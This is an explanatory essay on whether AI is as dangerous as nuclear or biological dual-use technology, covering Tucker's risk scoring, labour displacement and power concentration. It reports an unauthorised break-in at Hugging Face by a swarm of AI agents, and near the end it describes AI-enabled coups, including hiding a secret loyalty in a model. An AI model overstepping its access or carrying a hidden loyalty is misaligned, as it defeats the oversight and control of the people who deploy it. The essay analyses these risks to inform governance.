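# Is AI as dangerous to society as other dual-use technologies? How the question is assessed

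## What the comparison with other dual-use technologies asks

A dual-use technology is one that can be used for both good and harm, or for both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs. The laboratory methods that produce vaccines can also make a germ more dangerous. In recent years scientists, company heads and governments have described artificial intelligence (AI) as dual-use too, and some of them call it as dangerous as nuclear weapons or pandemics. They do not all mean the same thing by this, and whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean.

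### Dual-use and general-purpose

Export law mostly uses "dual-use" to mean having both civilian and military uses. The European Commission applies the term to any such item, including software, and US regulations define it similarly. Biologists usually use it for work that can bring both benefit and harm. A 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences described a dilemma in which the same techniques serve human betterment and bioterrorism. Harris, Acton and Lin trace both usages in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, along with a wider one from researchers at the University of Maryland, who include well-meant research that accidentally does harm. AI is dual-use by any of these definitions. Armies use it for decision support, and a system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve toxin.

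A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard cases. Nuclear technology is dual-use but not general-purpose. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that its most important political application is a weapon. They class AI with electricity and insist that it is "not a weapon at all". That fairly describes most AI use, but it does not settle how dangerous AI is. A technology present in every office, school and ministry does little harm per use, but it can harm a society in many more ways than one kept at guarded sites.

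The similar-sounding term "general-purpose AI" refers to the range of tasks a single system can perform. Over 100 experts helped to write the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The report defines general-purpose AI as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT is general-purpose AI, while a program that only reads X-rays is narrow AI.

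In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. Control of these systems has not kept up with their abilities. In July, without anyone's authorisation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

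The comparison also depends on how danger is defined. The simplest measure of risk multiplies how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. By this measure, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people is as risky as a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year, because both average 1,000 expected deaths a year. Yet a country can withstand the steady deaths for generations, while the single event might make it collapse. Two hazards with the same expected deaths can therefore differ greatly in societal risk, which is the chance of harm to a society's institutions, economy or population at large, beyond harm to a product's individual users.

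Both numbers are hard to obtain for AI. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some AI harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they have evidence only from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

Someone who says AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology may mean that it could do as much harm, that it would do a similar kind of harm, or that similar controls would contain it. Older technologies show that one of these claims can easily be true without the others.

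According to Harris and colleagues, biological weapons could in some circumstances rival nuclear weapons in destructiveness. They are harder to control, because biological materials and know-how exist all over the world and the source of an attack is hard to identify. The threat of retaliation, which has helped restrain nuclear states since 1945, therefore deters much less. A "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material, harms people partly through radiation, as a nuclear weapon does, but on a much smaller scale, contaminating a neighbourhood rather than destroying a city. The same control works for medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, whose makers must earn a licence before anyone uses the product, even though a drug's side effects have little in common with a meltdown.

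People who take the danger of AI seriously disagree about what kind of harm it would cause. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, compares the harm to nuclear winter, the slow failure of climate and harvests after a nuclear war, and rejects the comparison with a sudden nuclear strike. Its examples are disinformation that breeds distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation and synthetic media that weaken a shared sense of reality. The metaphor does not measure the harm, but it is coherent to expect enormous damage eventually without expecting a single catastrophic event.

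In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who does the harm. A president who launches nuclear weapons kills people directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that users later use maliciously at scale. Gibbons still holds that in both cases a single person has enormous responsibility.

How well AI can be controlled depends largely on whether it has an equivalent of plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear regime works because its members control materials that nobody can do without. AI's closest equivalent is the advanced computer chip. A handful of firms dominate chip production, but smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a finished model. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find the comparison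 more useful for the early stages of development, because bombs and advanced models both need finite physical inputs and few actors hold enough of them. They think it fails at later stages. No technical threshold separates a peaceful model from a harmful one in the way that bomb-grade enrichment separates a power programme from a weapons programme, and once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread. The two pairs disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Chip controls may limit who builds the most capable models for a while, but they do little about the models already in circulation.

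The size of the possible harms is also hard to compare, because many of the worst AI scenarios involve the technologies to which people compare AI. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites a 2025 study by RAND, a US research institute. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if militaries built AI into the chain of decision. They also thought AI might transform the design of synthetic pathogens, though humans would still carry out the attack. If an AI-designed pathogen caused a pandemic, the deaths would count as harm from both biotechnology and AI, so a table that ranked the technologies as if their harms were separate would count those deaths twice.

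### The public comparison, 2023 to autumn 2026

Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology in 2019, but the comparison became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories were making a claim about the size and urgency of the risk, and they left open how AI would cause extinction and which controls would prevent it.

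Other people soon proposed specific controls. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants. Scholars began to search nuclear history for lessons. People who wanted to develop AI faster also drew on that history. Gibbons notes that a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. The nuclear analogy can support both a treaty and a crash programme, so it gives a government little help in choosing between them.

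The argument intensified in September 2026, after AI company employees resigned with public warnings and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in founding modern AI, said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", that treaties and institutions should manage. He described the destruction of humanity as an extreme case and said that the shutdown of a banking system would also be "very, very serious". His comparison is therefore mainly about control and does not depend on extinction alone.

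A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio made a more specific request. He asked governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. His model was now the nuclear power plant rather than the bomb. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, drew on the same model when he resigned.

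Yann LeCun, a fellow winner of the 2018 Turing Award and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the alarm at an event in Seoul on 12 October. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. He also said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. His remarks appear in a South Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

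LeCun's jet comparison supports the case for safety standards more than it seems to. Aircraft are safe because regulators don't let unproven ones carry passengers, and Bengio's list also includes aviation. The two men disagree sharply about the likelihood of catastrophe, but perhaps much less about whether standards should exist. LeCun also said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, "except" in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, since the July breach of Hugging Face was carried out through software. The breach shows that a system can do unauthorised damage well before it is capable enough to control people, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world.

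Other sceptics disputed the size claim or questioned motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), though the essay's subtitle grants that AI's dangers are real. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, suspected the big American companies of wanting to slow their rivals and keep their lead. The linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of using talk of catastrophe to distract from problems they already cause. *Professor med KI-advarsel*, a Norwegian news report in Teknisk Ukeblad, reports both criticisms alongside Bengio's warning. Self-interest is a good reason to discount what the companies say about their own products. It is a much weaker reason to discount Bengio, who runs a non-profit and wants the companies to be licensed.

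### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that considering only misuse and accidents, as much of this exchange does, is too narrow. Misuse risk is the chance that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step in the chain of causes that leads to harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes incentives and institutions so that even competent, well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices.

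Their example is the European railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and according to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. The point holds either way, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

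The test is to imagine one person behaving differently. If the danger would fall a great deal when a terrorist lost access or an engineer took more care, misuse or accident describes it well. If the danger would stay about the same, its cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare a structural danger to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off. In their main AI case, better data processing lets a state track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival fears losing its ability to strike back and escalates early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve any AI. They apply the same reasoning to monopoly and the displacement of workers.

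Real events seldom fit one label. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes, and the distinction matters in practice because better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure.

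Bengio told the Security Council about three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control of AI. They correspond roughly to misuse, structure and accident, although someone can also concentrate power on purpose. The nuclear comparison fits the first and third better than the second. There are clear nuclear precedents for keeping dangerous material from terrorists and for preventing reactor accidents, but it is much harder to say what the precedent would be for an economy in which a few firms own the most productive technology.

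The term "systemic risk" is used in two ways. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model that helps one group to build a biological weapon therefore poses a systemic risk under the Act, while the Safety Report classes the same danger as malicious use. From here on, "systemic risk" has only the Act's meaning, and "structural risk" means harm that comes from changed incentives and institutions and doesn't require an accident or a hostile user.

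## Scoring dual-use technologies by risk of misuse and ease of control

Some of the most systematic attempts to assess individual dual-use technologies come from biology, where difficult cases arose early. In 2001, Australian researchers working on a contraceptive vaccine for mice added a single immune gene to the normally mild mousepox virus. The altered virus killed the mice, even vaccinated ones. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so the same change might make a human virus deadlier and resistant to vaccines. The researchers hesitated before publishing their results. Later that year, someone mailed letters laced with anthrax to US senators and journalists, and five people died.

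A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded by listing seven types of experiment that should pass a security review before they go ahead. A federal advisory board then defined "dual-use research of concern" as, roughly, research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment.

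The definition only helps if reviewers know where to look. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Evans (2022) complains that US policy focused mostly on known pathogens and gave little attention to anything else. His example is a drug company that used AI models to predict toxicity so that chemists could avoid it. When its researchers set the models to favor toxicity instead, they had 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They had never thought of doing this until a security conference invited them to speak. Evans concludes that all research is dual-use. He may well be right, but regulators would still have to decide what to look at first.

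### Tucker's nine parameters

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, tried to set that order of priority. In *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010), he acknowledges that even a hammer can be a murder weapon, but he considers only new technologies that could do more harm than existing ones. He took many of his candidates from the National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), whose committee had thought it futile to list future threats. About 20 contributors examined 14 chemical and biological technologies using the same questions. The final version was published in 2012, after Tucker's death, as *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*.

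Four parameters determine the risk of misuse:

- **Accessibility** is how easily a non-specialist can get the technology, and whether an individual, a group or only a state could afford it.
- **Ease of misuse** is how much expertise a user needs, including skills that people can learn only through practice.
- **Magnitude of harm** covers deaths and injuries, economic cost, terror and social disruption, and damage to arms-control treaties.
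- **Imminence** is how soon a malicious person could exploit the technology in its present state.

The raters score each parameter high, medium or low and average the four. A technology with a low average goes on a watch list. For the others they go on to assess governability, meaning how far laws, norms or other measures can control the technology. This has five parameters:

- **Embodiment** is whether the technology consists of hardware or information. Hardware is easier to control, because people can send information anywhere without anyone noticing.
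- **Maturity** is how far the technology has moved from research to general sale. Control works best between the prototype and the first sales. Before that nobody can judge the risk well, and afterwards too many people have the technology.
- **Number of disciplines** matters because each profession has its own culture and its own awareness of danger, so a technology that combines many of them is harder to govern.
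- **Rate of advance** matters because rules lag behind a fast-moving technology.
- **International diffusion** is the number of countries that have the technology. The more there are, the more governments have to agree.

The average governability score determines which instruments to consider. If it is high, governments can use the full range, including binding law. If it is medium, Tucker recommends voluntary guidelines and self-regulation. If it is low, he doubts that much would work beyond education, codes of conduct and similar appeals to professional norms. A cost-benefit analysis then weighs the security gain from each measure against the benefits people would lose.

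### What the 14 technologies scored

Only one technology in the 2012 book scored high on both risk and governability, according to Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. This was the chemical micro process device, a miniature reactor that lets manufacturers control reactions precisely and reduce waste. It could also let someone make nerve agents in a small building that doesn't look like a chemical plant. The device is feasible to control because it is hardware and only about 20 companies sold it in 2010. Five others had a mixture of high and medium scores and came next in priority: the synthesis of viral genomes, combinatorial chemistry, psychoactive drugs, protein engineering and the synthesis of peptides that regulate the body.

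The 2010 version had put two technologies in the top category, including viral genome synthesis, which is building a virus's complete genetic material from chemicals, without a sample of the virus. It had left psychoactive drugs out of the priority group because Tucker judged them hard to govern. Neither technology is likely to have changed much in two years, so the raters probably changed their minds.

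The raters also averaged loosely in the 2010 tables. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, rational vaccine design and transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression that uses a magnetic coil, both average 1.75 for risk. Yet the raters called the vaccine work medium risk and the coil low risk. The coil's lower rating is sensible because it can harm only one person at a time, but it doesn't follow from the averages. Viral genome synthesis averages exactly 2 for governability, which is medium, but the raters called it high.

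### From artefacts to knowledge

Older assessments of chemical and biological risk concentrated on materials and equipment. Tucker thought this inadequate because technology also includes people, processes and know-how, and because many new techniques need only equipment that every laboratory has. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995, owned a machine for copying DNA. This would worry an inspector who judged risk by equipment, but the cult apparently used the machine only for an initiation rite based on its leader's DNA. Its biological attacks injured nobody, partly because it had acquired a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

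The history of VX's chemical family supports the same view. After the Second World War, Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare establishment, was short of money and asked chemical companies to report any very toxic compounds they found. Many companies resisted. The one useful result was Amiton, a pesticide that had proved too poisonous for farm use, which Porton Down turned into the first V-series nerve agent. Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer, who wrote this case study for Tucker, argue that Amiton became a weapon because officials wanted one and built a network of people to develop it, not just because it was toxic.

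If knowledge matters more than equipment, the risk of misuse depends heavily on how easily that knowledge spreads. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Tucker, 2011) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which a scientist can write down as a recipe, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice or from a teacher. Some tacit knowledge is shared across a whole team and is especially hard to transfer. Kathleen Vogel studied the laboratory that built poliovirus from scratch in 2002 and found that its published method was not enough, because preparing the cell extract failed unless the researchers knew certain tricks and could recognise the right sensory cues.

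Other scholars expect "de-skilling", in which automation and ready-made kits reduce the skill a task requires. This has already happened to gene cloning, which some high-school students can now do. But de-skilling tends to affect single steps, and making a weapon takes many. Someone who had built a virus would still have to grow it in quantity, stabilise it and spread it as a fine aerosol, and few people know how. Past predictions of de-skilling have also failed. Between 1925 and 1955, promoters of radium and X-rays wrongly promised that amateur gardeners would soon breed their own new plants.

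Moodie concludes that governments can hope to eliminate a threat that depends on scarce material but can only manage a risk that depends on knowledge. Nuclear policy gave them little practice at managing such risks, and he wishes Tucker had explored further what new measures this would take.

### Nuclear weapons, viral genomes and AI on one scale

The column on viral genomes gives Tucker's own scores from 2010. He never scored nuclear weapons or AI, so the scores for them below were made for this comparison using his definitions. They are illustrative, and other raters could reasonably differ. The scores for nuclear weapons consider misuse by a group or government that does not yet have any.

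Some of the AI scores depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests or close accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

| Parameter | Nuclear weapons technology | Viral genome synthesis (Tucker) | General-purpose AI |
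|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Low: bomb material is scarce and costly to make | High: suppliers sell genetic sequences online | High: anyone can open an account or download a model |
| Ease of misuse | Low: a deliverable bomb takes a national programme | Medium: building long sequences is partly an art | Private weights, medium: the developer can block requests. Public weights, high: users can remove the safeguards |
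| Magnitude of harm | High: one bomb can destroy a city | High: could recreate dangerous viruses | High, but disputed: the worst cases depend on future abilities |
| Imminence | Low: a newcomer needs years | High: technical barriers remain but are falling | High: criminals already use it for fraud |
| **Average risk** | **1.5** | **2.75** | **2.75 private, 3 public** |
| Embodiment | High: rare materials and large plants | High: DNA synthesisers plus know-how | Private, medium: chips and guarded files. Public, low: a file that anyone can copy |
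| Maturity | Medium: long established | Medium: on commercial sale | Medium: on commercial sale |
| Disciplines combined | Medium: physics, chemistry, explosives engineering | Medium: biotechnology, engineering, computing | Medium: computer science, statistics, chip design |
| Rate of advance | High: enrichment methods have barely changed in decades | Low: rapid gains in speed, accuracy and cost | Low: abilities improve from month to month |
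| International diffusion | High: fewer than ten countries supply the key technology | Medium: about 50 companies worldwide | Private, medium: few leading developers, users everywhere. Public, low: copies can be anywhere |
| **Average governability** | **2.6** | **2** | **1.8 private, 1.4 public** |

In the risk row, nuclear weapons technology scores 1.5, which is absurdly lower than the 1.75 for a magnetic coil that treats depression. Because the score is an average, easy access to a fairly harmless device can outweigh the power to destroy a city. Tucker also defines medium risk in words, as either an imminent danger of misuse or a potential for large-scale harm, and this definition gives a more sensible result because it would put nuclear technology at medium. Who is assumed to misuse the technology matters even more. Nuclear technology would score high on all four risk parameters if the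 misuser were a government that already has an arsenal.

AI's higher average means that an outsider could start to misuse AI much sooner, and with much less effort, than nuclear weapons, but it does not make AI the more dangerous of the two. AI resembles gene synthesis more than nuclear weapons in how quickly and easily an outsider could misuse it, and also in its governability scores.

They also fit an earlier ranking. In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the 2016 volume on dual-use governance, Harris calls nuclear technology the most governable and information technology the least, with biology in between. Nuclear technology began under government control and needs a few identifiable materials, while cyber weapons mostly need a computer. Harris adds that governments had made no concerted effort to control cyberattacks, perhaps partly because the attacks had apparently killed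 nobody. That reason has little to do with the technology itself, and a similar reluctance could hold back AI rules until a disaster occurs, however governable AI is in theory.

Publishing a model's weights changes three of the nine scores: ease of misuse, embodiment and international diffusion. Average governability falls from 1.8 to 1.4, or from medium to low. Under Tucker's rules, a government then has little more than education and codes of conduct to work with. Since a developer cannot recall public weights, the best time to control a model is before release, which is also consistent with Tucker's advice on maturity.

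Even if model weights are kept private, AI reaches only medium governability, for which Tucker recommends voluntary measures. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to license the most advanced AI goes further. But the medium rating is only a weak argument against licensing, because Tucker allows that a technology that is hard to govern as a whole may have one critical element that can be controlled, such as the DNA synthesisers on which synthetic biology depends. For AI, that element could be the few companies that train the most capable models.

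AI's score for ease of misuse is probably its least reliable, because the difficulty varies so much with the purpose. Writing a fraudulent email takes almost no skill, while building a biological weapon takes all the tacit knowledge that Vogel described. Whether a chatbot can supply any of that knowledge has to be tested by experiment.

### Subjective scores and presumed malice

Moodie admires the case studies but asks whether another group of equally qualified experts would have given the same scores. Even the original team made two changes to its scores between 2010 and 2012, which suggests that another group might have scored differently. Such differences could matter a great deal, because Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak wanted a new body, perhaps in the US president's executive office, to set priorities with this method. Politics can also influence assessments that rely on experts,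 and an article from Harvard's Belfer Center faults earlier reports on intelligence about the life sciences for ignoring that influence.

Scoring still has some use, since an explicit score at least lets a critic see which judgement to dispute. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a later National Academies study for the US Defense Department ranked threats from synthetic biology by similar criteria, including ease of use and the expertise an attack would need.

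Moodie's other main objection concerns motive. Tucker's method presumes that some people have malign intent, even though he wrote that intent is crucial to whether anyone misuses a technology, a claim the Amiton case supports. Tucker argued that including intent as a parameter would require speculation about motives, for which there is little evidence, especially outside governments. He also expected the range of possible misusers to grow. Tucker (2008) predicted that advanced biological techniques would eventually reach extremist groups and gifted loners, although two years later he still thought chemical or biological terrorism unlikely.

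Moodie replies that estimating intent is very difficult but belongs in any risk assessment. He is right about a technology that only a few hundred specialists can use, since all of them may be harmless. Presuming that some users intend harm is much safer for AI, which has more than a billion users. Some of them certainly do, and the open question is how much harm they can cause.

The method has a larger gap, which better scoring would not close. Tucker's definition of harm is broad enough to include economic damage and social chaos, but three of his four risk parameters make sense only if someone is misusing the technology. Sprinkle's (2013) review of the book notes that recklessness and accidents require no malice, and that the book has little on laboratory safety and barely mentions environmental damage. Structural risk is missing altogether. If thousands of firms replaced their clerks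 with AI and a region's economy collapsed, a rater would have nothing to enter under ease of misuse, because every firm would have used the product as its maker intended. If this were AI's only danger, Tucker's procedure would put it on the watch list.

### Early dual-use analyses of AI

In 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published one of the first prominent studies of AI as a dual-use technology, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered attacks on computers, physical attacks such as those with drones, and political manipulation. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, new ones possible, and attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. They urged AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and to learn from fields with more experience, such as computer security. They expressly left out indirect threats such as mass unemployment,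 and the danger that competing developers with no malicious aims would neglect safety.

A year later OpenAI put some of this advice into practice. It held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it released the weights in stages over the following months. The model was weak by today's standards, but the episode established that a developer could treat releasing weights as a security decision.

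In 2023 Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed that AI developers borrow from biology more directly, by adapting its criteria for dual-use research of concern to large language models. But those criteria are for picking out unusual projects from many harmless ones. Nearly every important advance in general-purpose models would qualify, because making a model better at chemistry or programming helps honest and dishonest users alike. The criteria also cover only what others could "directly misapply", so they again exclude harm from ordinary use.

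## How widespread use of a technology can harm society without misuse

Harm from ordinary use involves no attacker whose skill or equipment could be scored, so the analyst has to trace the chain of causes. This means working out how people adopting a technology for sensible reasons could leave society worse off, and checking the assumptions behind each step.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause: people who misuse AI, systems that pursue the wrong goals, or "emergent threats no single actor intended". The last group is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk. It includes five risks that build up slowly: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking-in of present values, and enfeeblement, in which people lose the ability to do tasks they have handed over to machines.

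Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) cover a wider range of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. From 1,781 documents they selected 86, which they used to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of those risks. Because they follow the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, their list mixes structural risks with cyber warfare and rogue AI. They ordered the categories alphabetically and did not judge how plausible any of them is, so the list shows which risks scholars write about but not how likely those risks are. Both lists include labour, power and the state of public information, and each of these has a theory detailed enough to check step by step.

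### Labour: displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out an influential theory of automation in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A law firm, for example, has to find precedents, draft contracts and reassure clients, and software may take over finding precedents long before it takes over reassuring clients.

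Automation affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways. The displacement effect lowers it, because people have fewer tasks to do. The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production expands the economy, which then needs more of the tasks that people still perform. Acemoglu and Restrepo add a third effect, reinstatement, which comes from new tasks that people do better than machines.

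In the simplest version of the model, each task receives a fixed share of total spending. Labour's share of income then equals the share of tasks that people perform, and the average wage follows from it:

average wage = labour's share × total output ÷ number of workers

Suppose 100 workers perform 60% of the tasks in an economy that produces $10 million a year, and earn 60% of the income. That is $6 million, or $60,000 each. Machines then take over some of the work, and the workers' share of income falls to 50%. If output grows by 10%, to $11 million, the workers share $5.5 million and the average wage drops to $55,000. If output grows by 20%, to $12 million, they share $6 million and the average wage returns to $60,000. The average worker is better off only if output grows by more than 20%.

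That is a lot of growth to expect from automating a tenth of all tasks. If the amount of capital stays fixed, the same model implies that machines would have to do those tasks for roughly a sixth of what workers cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry about "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout tills, which are just cheap enough to replace a worker but add little to output. Machines that raise output more can be better for wages.

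In the model's long run, high profits attract investment, and if investors keep adding capital until its return falls back to the old level, wages end up higher than they started, even when each machine saves only a little. But labour's share stays at 50%, the adjustment may take years, and a higher average wage does little to help a clerk whose skills employers no longer want.

The example assumes that everyone stays in work and that no new tasks appear. Economic history gives good reason to doubt the second assumption. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers had jobs introduced since 1970, according to *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center. The study it summarises, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), finds that new work pays better than additional jobs in old occupations because it demands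 scarce expertise. They think this helps to explain why labour's share of income held up through decades of automation. If new tasks restored labour's share to 60% in the example, workers would gain from any growth, however small.

How much protection this offers depends on how many new tasks appear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the spread of AI through production. Labour's share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and at about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The strength of the new-task effect is an assumption of the simulation, so these results show how much labour's share depends on it, but not which value is realistic.

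Autor and colleagues also trace new tasks to surges of demand in particular places and periods, so such tasks don't appear automatically. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that AI could create many new tasks by extending what workers can judge or learn, but that firms and developers have stronger incentives to automate. It proposes changes to tax law and antitrust enforcement, among other policies, to correct this imbalance.

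More fundamentally, the historical argument relies on people being better than machines at the new tasks. Earlier machines could do only what they were built for, so a new task usually went to a person first. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens if computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

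A fall in labour's share of income needn't make workers poor. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Fortune (2026), average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. If output rose a hundredfold and wages doubled, labour's share would fall from 60% to 1.2%, but each worker could buy twice as much.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a much grimmer chain, in which displaced people end up unable to afford basic survival needs. Much of the difference depends on Restrepo's condition. Land and energy are scarce too, and if data centres outbid households for them, a doubled wage might buy less food and heating than the old one. It also matters who owns the machines, since someone with shares in them could live well without a wage. The job statistics so far are a separate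 matter, because this theory mostly concerns AI more capable than today's.

### Power: what rulers and firms need from people

Workers who together earned only 1.2% of national income might still be comfortable, but they would have little to bargain with. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on this loss of leverage. People influence institutions partly through explicit means, such as votes and purchases, and partly because those institutions cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs staff and customers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when nobody campaigns for it.

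In one scenario, AI becomes cheaper or better than people at much of the work that firms and ministries do. They adopt it one task at a time, with good reason each time. Governments come to draw more of their revenue from AI-run businesses and less from wages. Funding schools and hospitals and protecting civil liberties then costs the state as much as before but brings it less in return. Elections may continue, but officials rely on AI systems to draft laws and run services, and voters find it harder to understand or change what the state does. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system resisting human control.

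Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, its ministries and most of its economy. No state has yet needed its people for almost nothing, so it is unknown whether good institutions would survive that change.

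*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a sudden version of the danger. The coup itself would be deliberate misuse, but the structural harm comes earlier, when machines replace the people who could have refused to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of obedient machines would have attacked unless its designers had built it to refuse.

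Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could help a small group to seize a state:

- A head of government or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person, whatever the law requires.
- Someone involved in building a model could hide a secret loyalty in it. Ministries and armed forces might then install the model without knowing whom it obeys.
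- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design while everyone else had weaker systems.

All three assume that AI can do the work of the officials, soldiers and hackers whom a coup needs, and that only a few people control it. Wider control could help prevent a coup. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make models refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several parties to share access to the strongest systems. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide.

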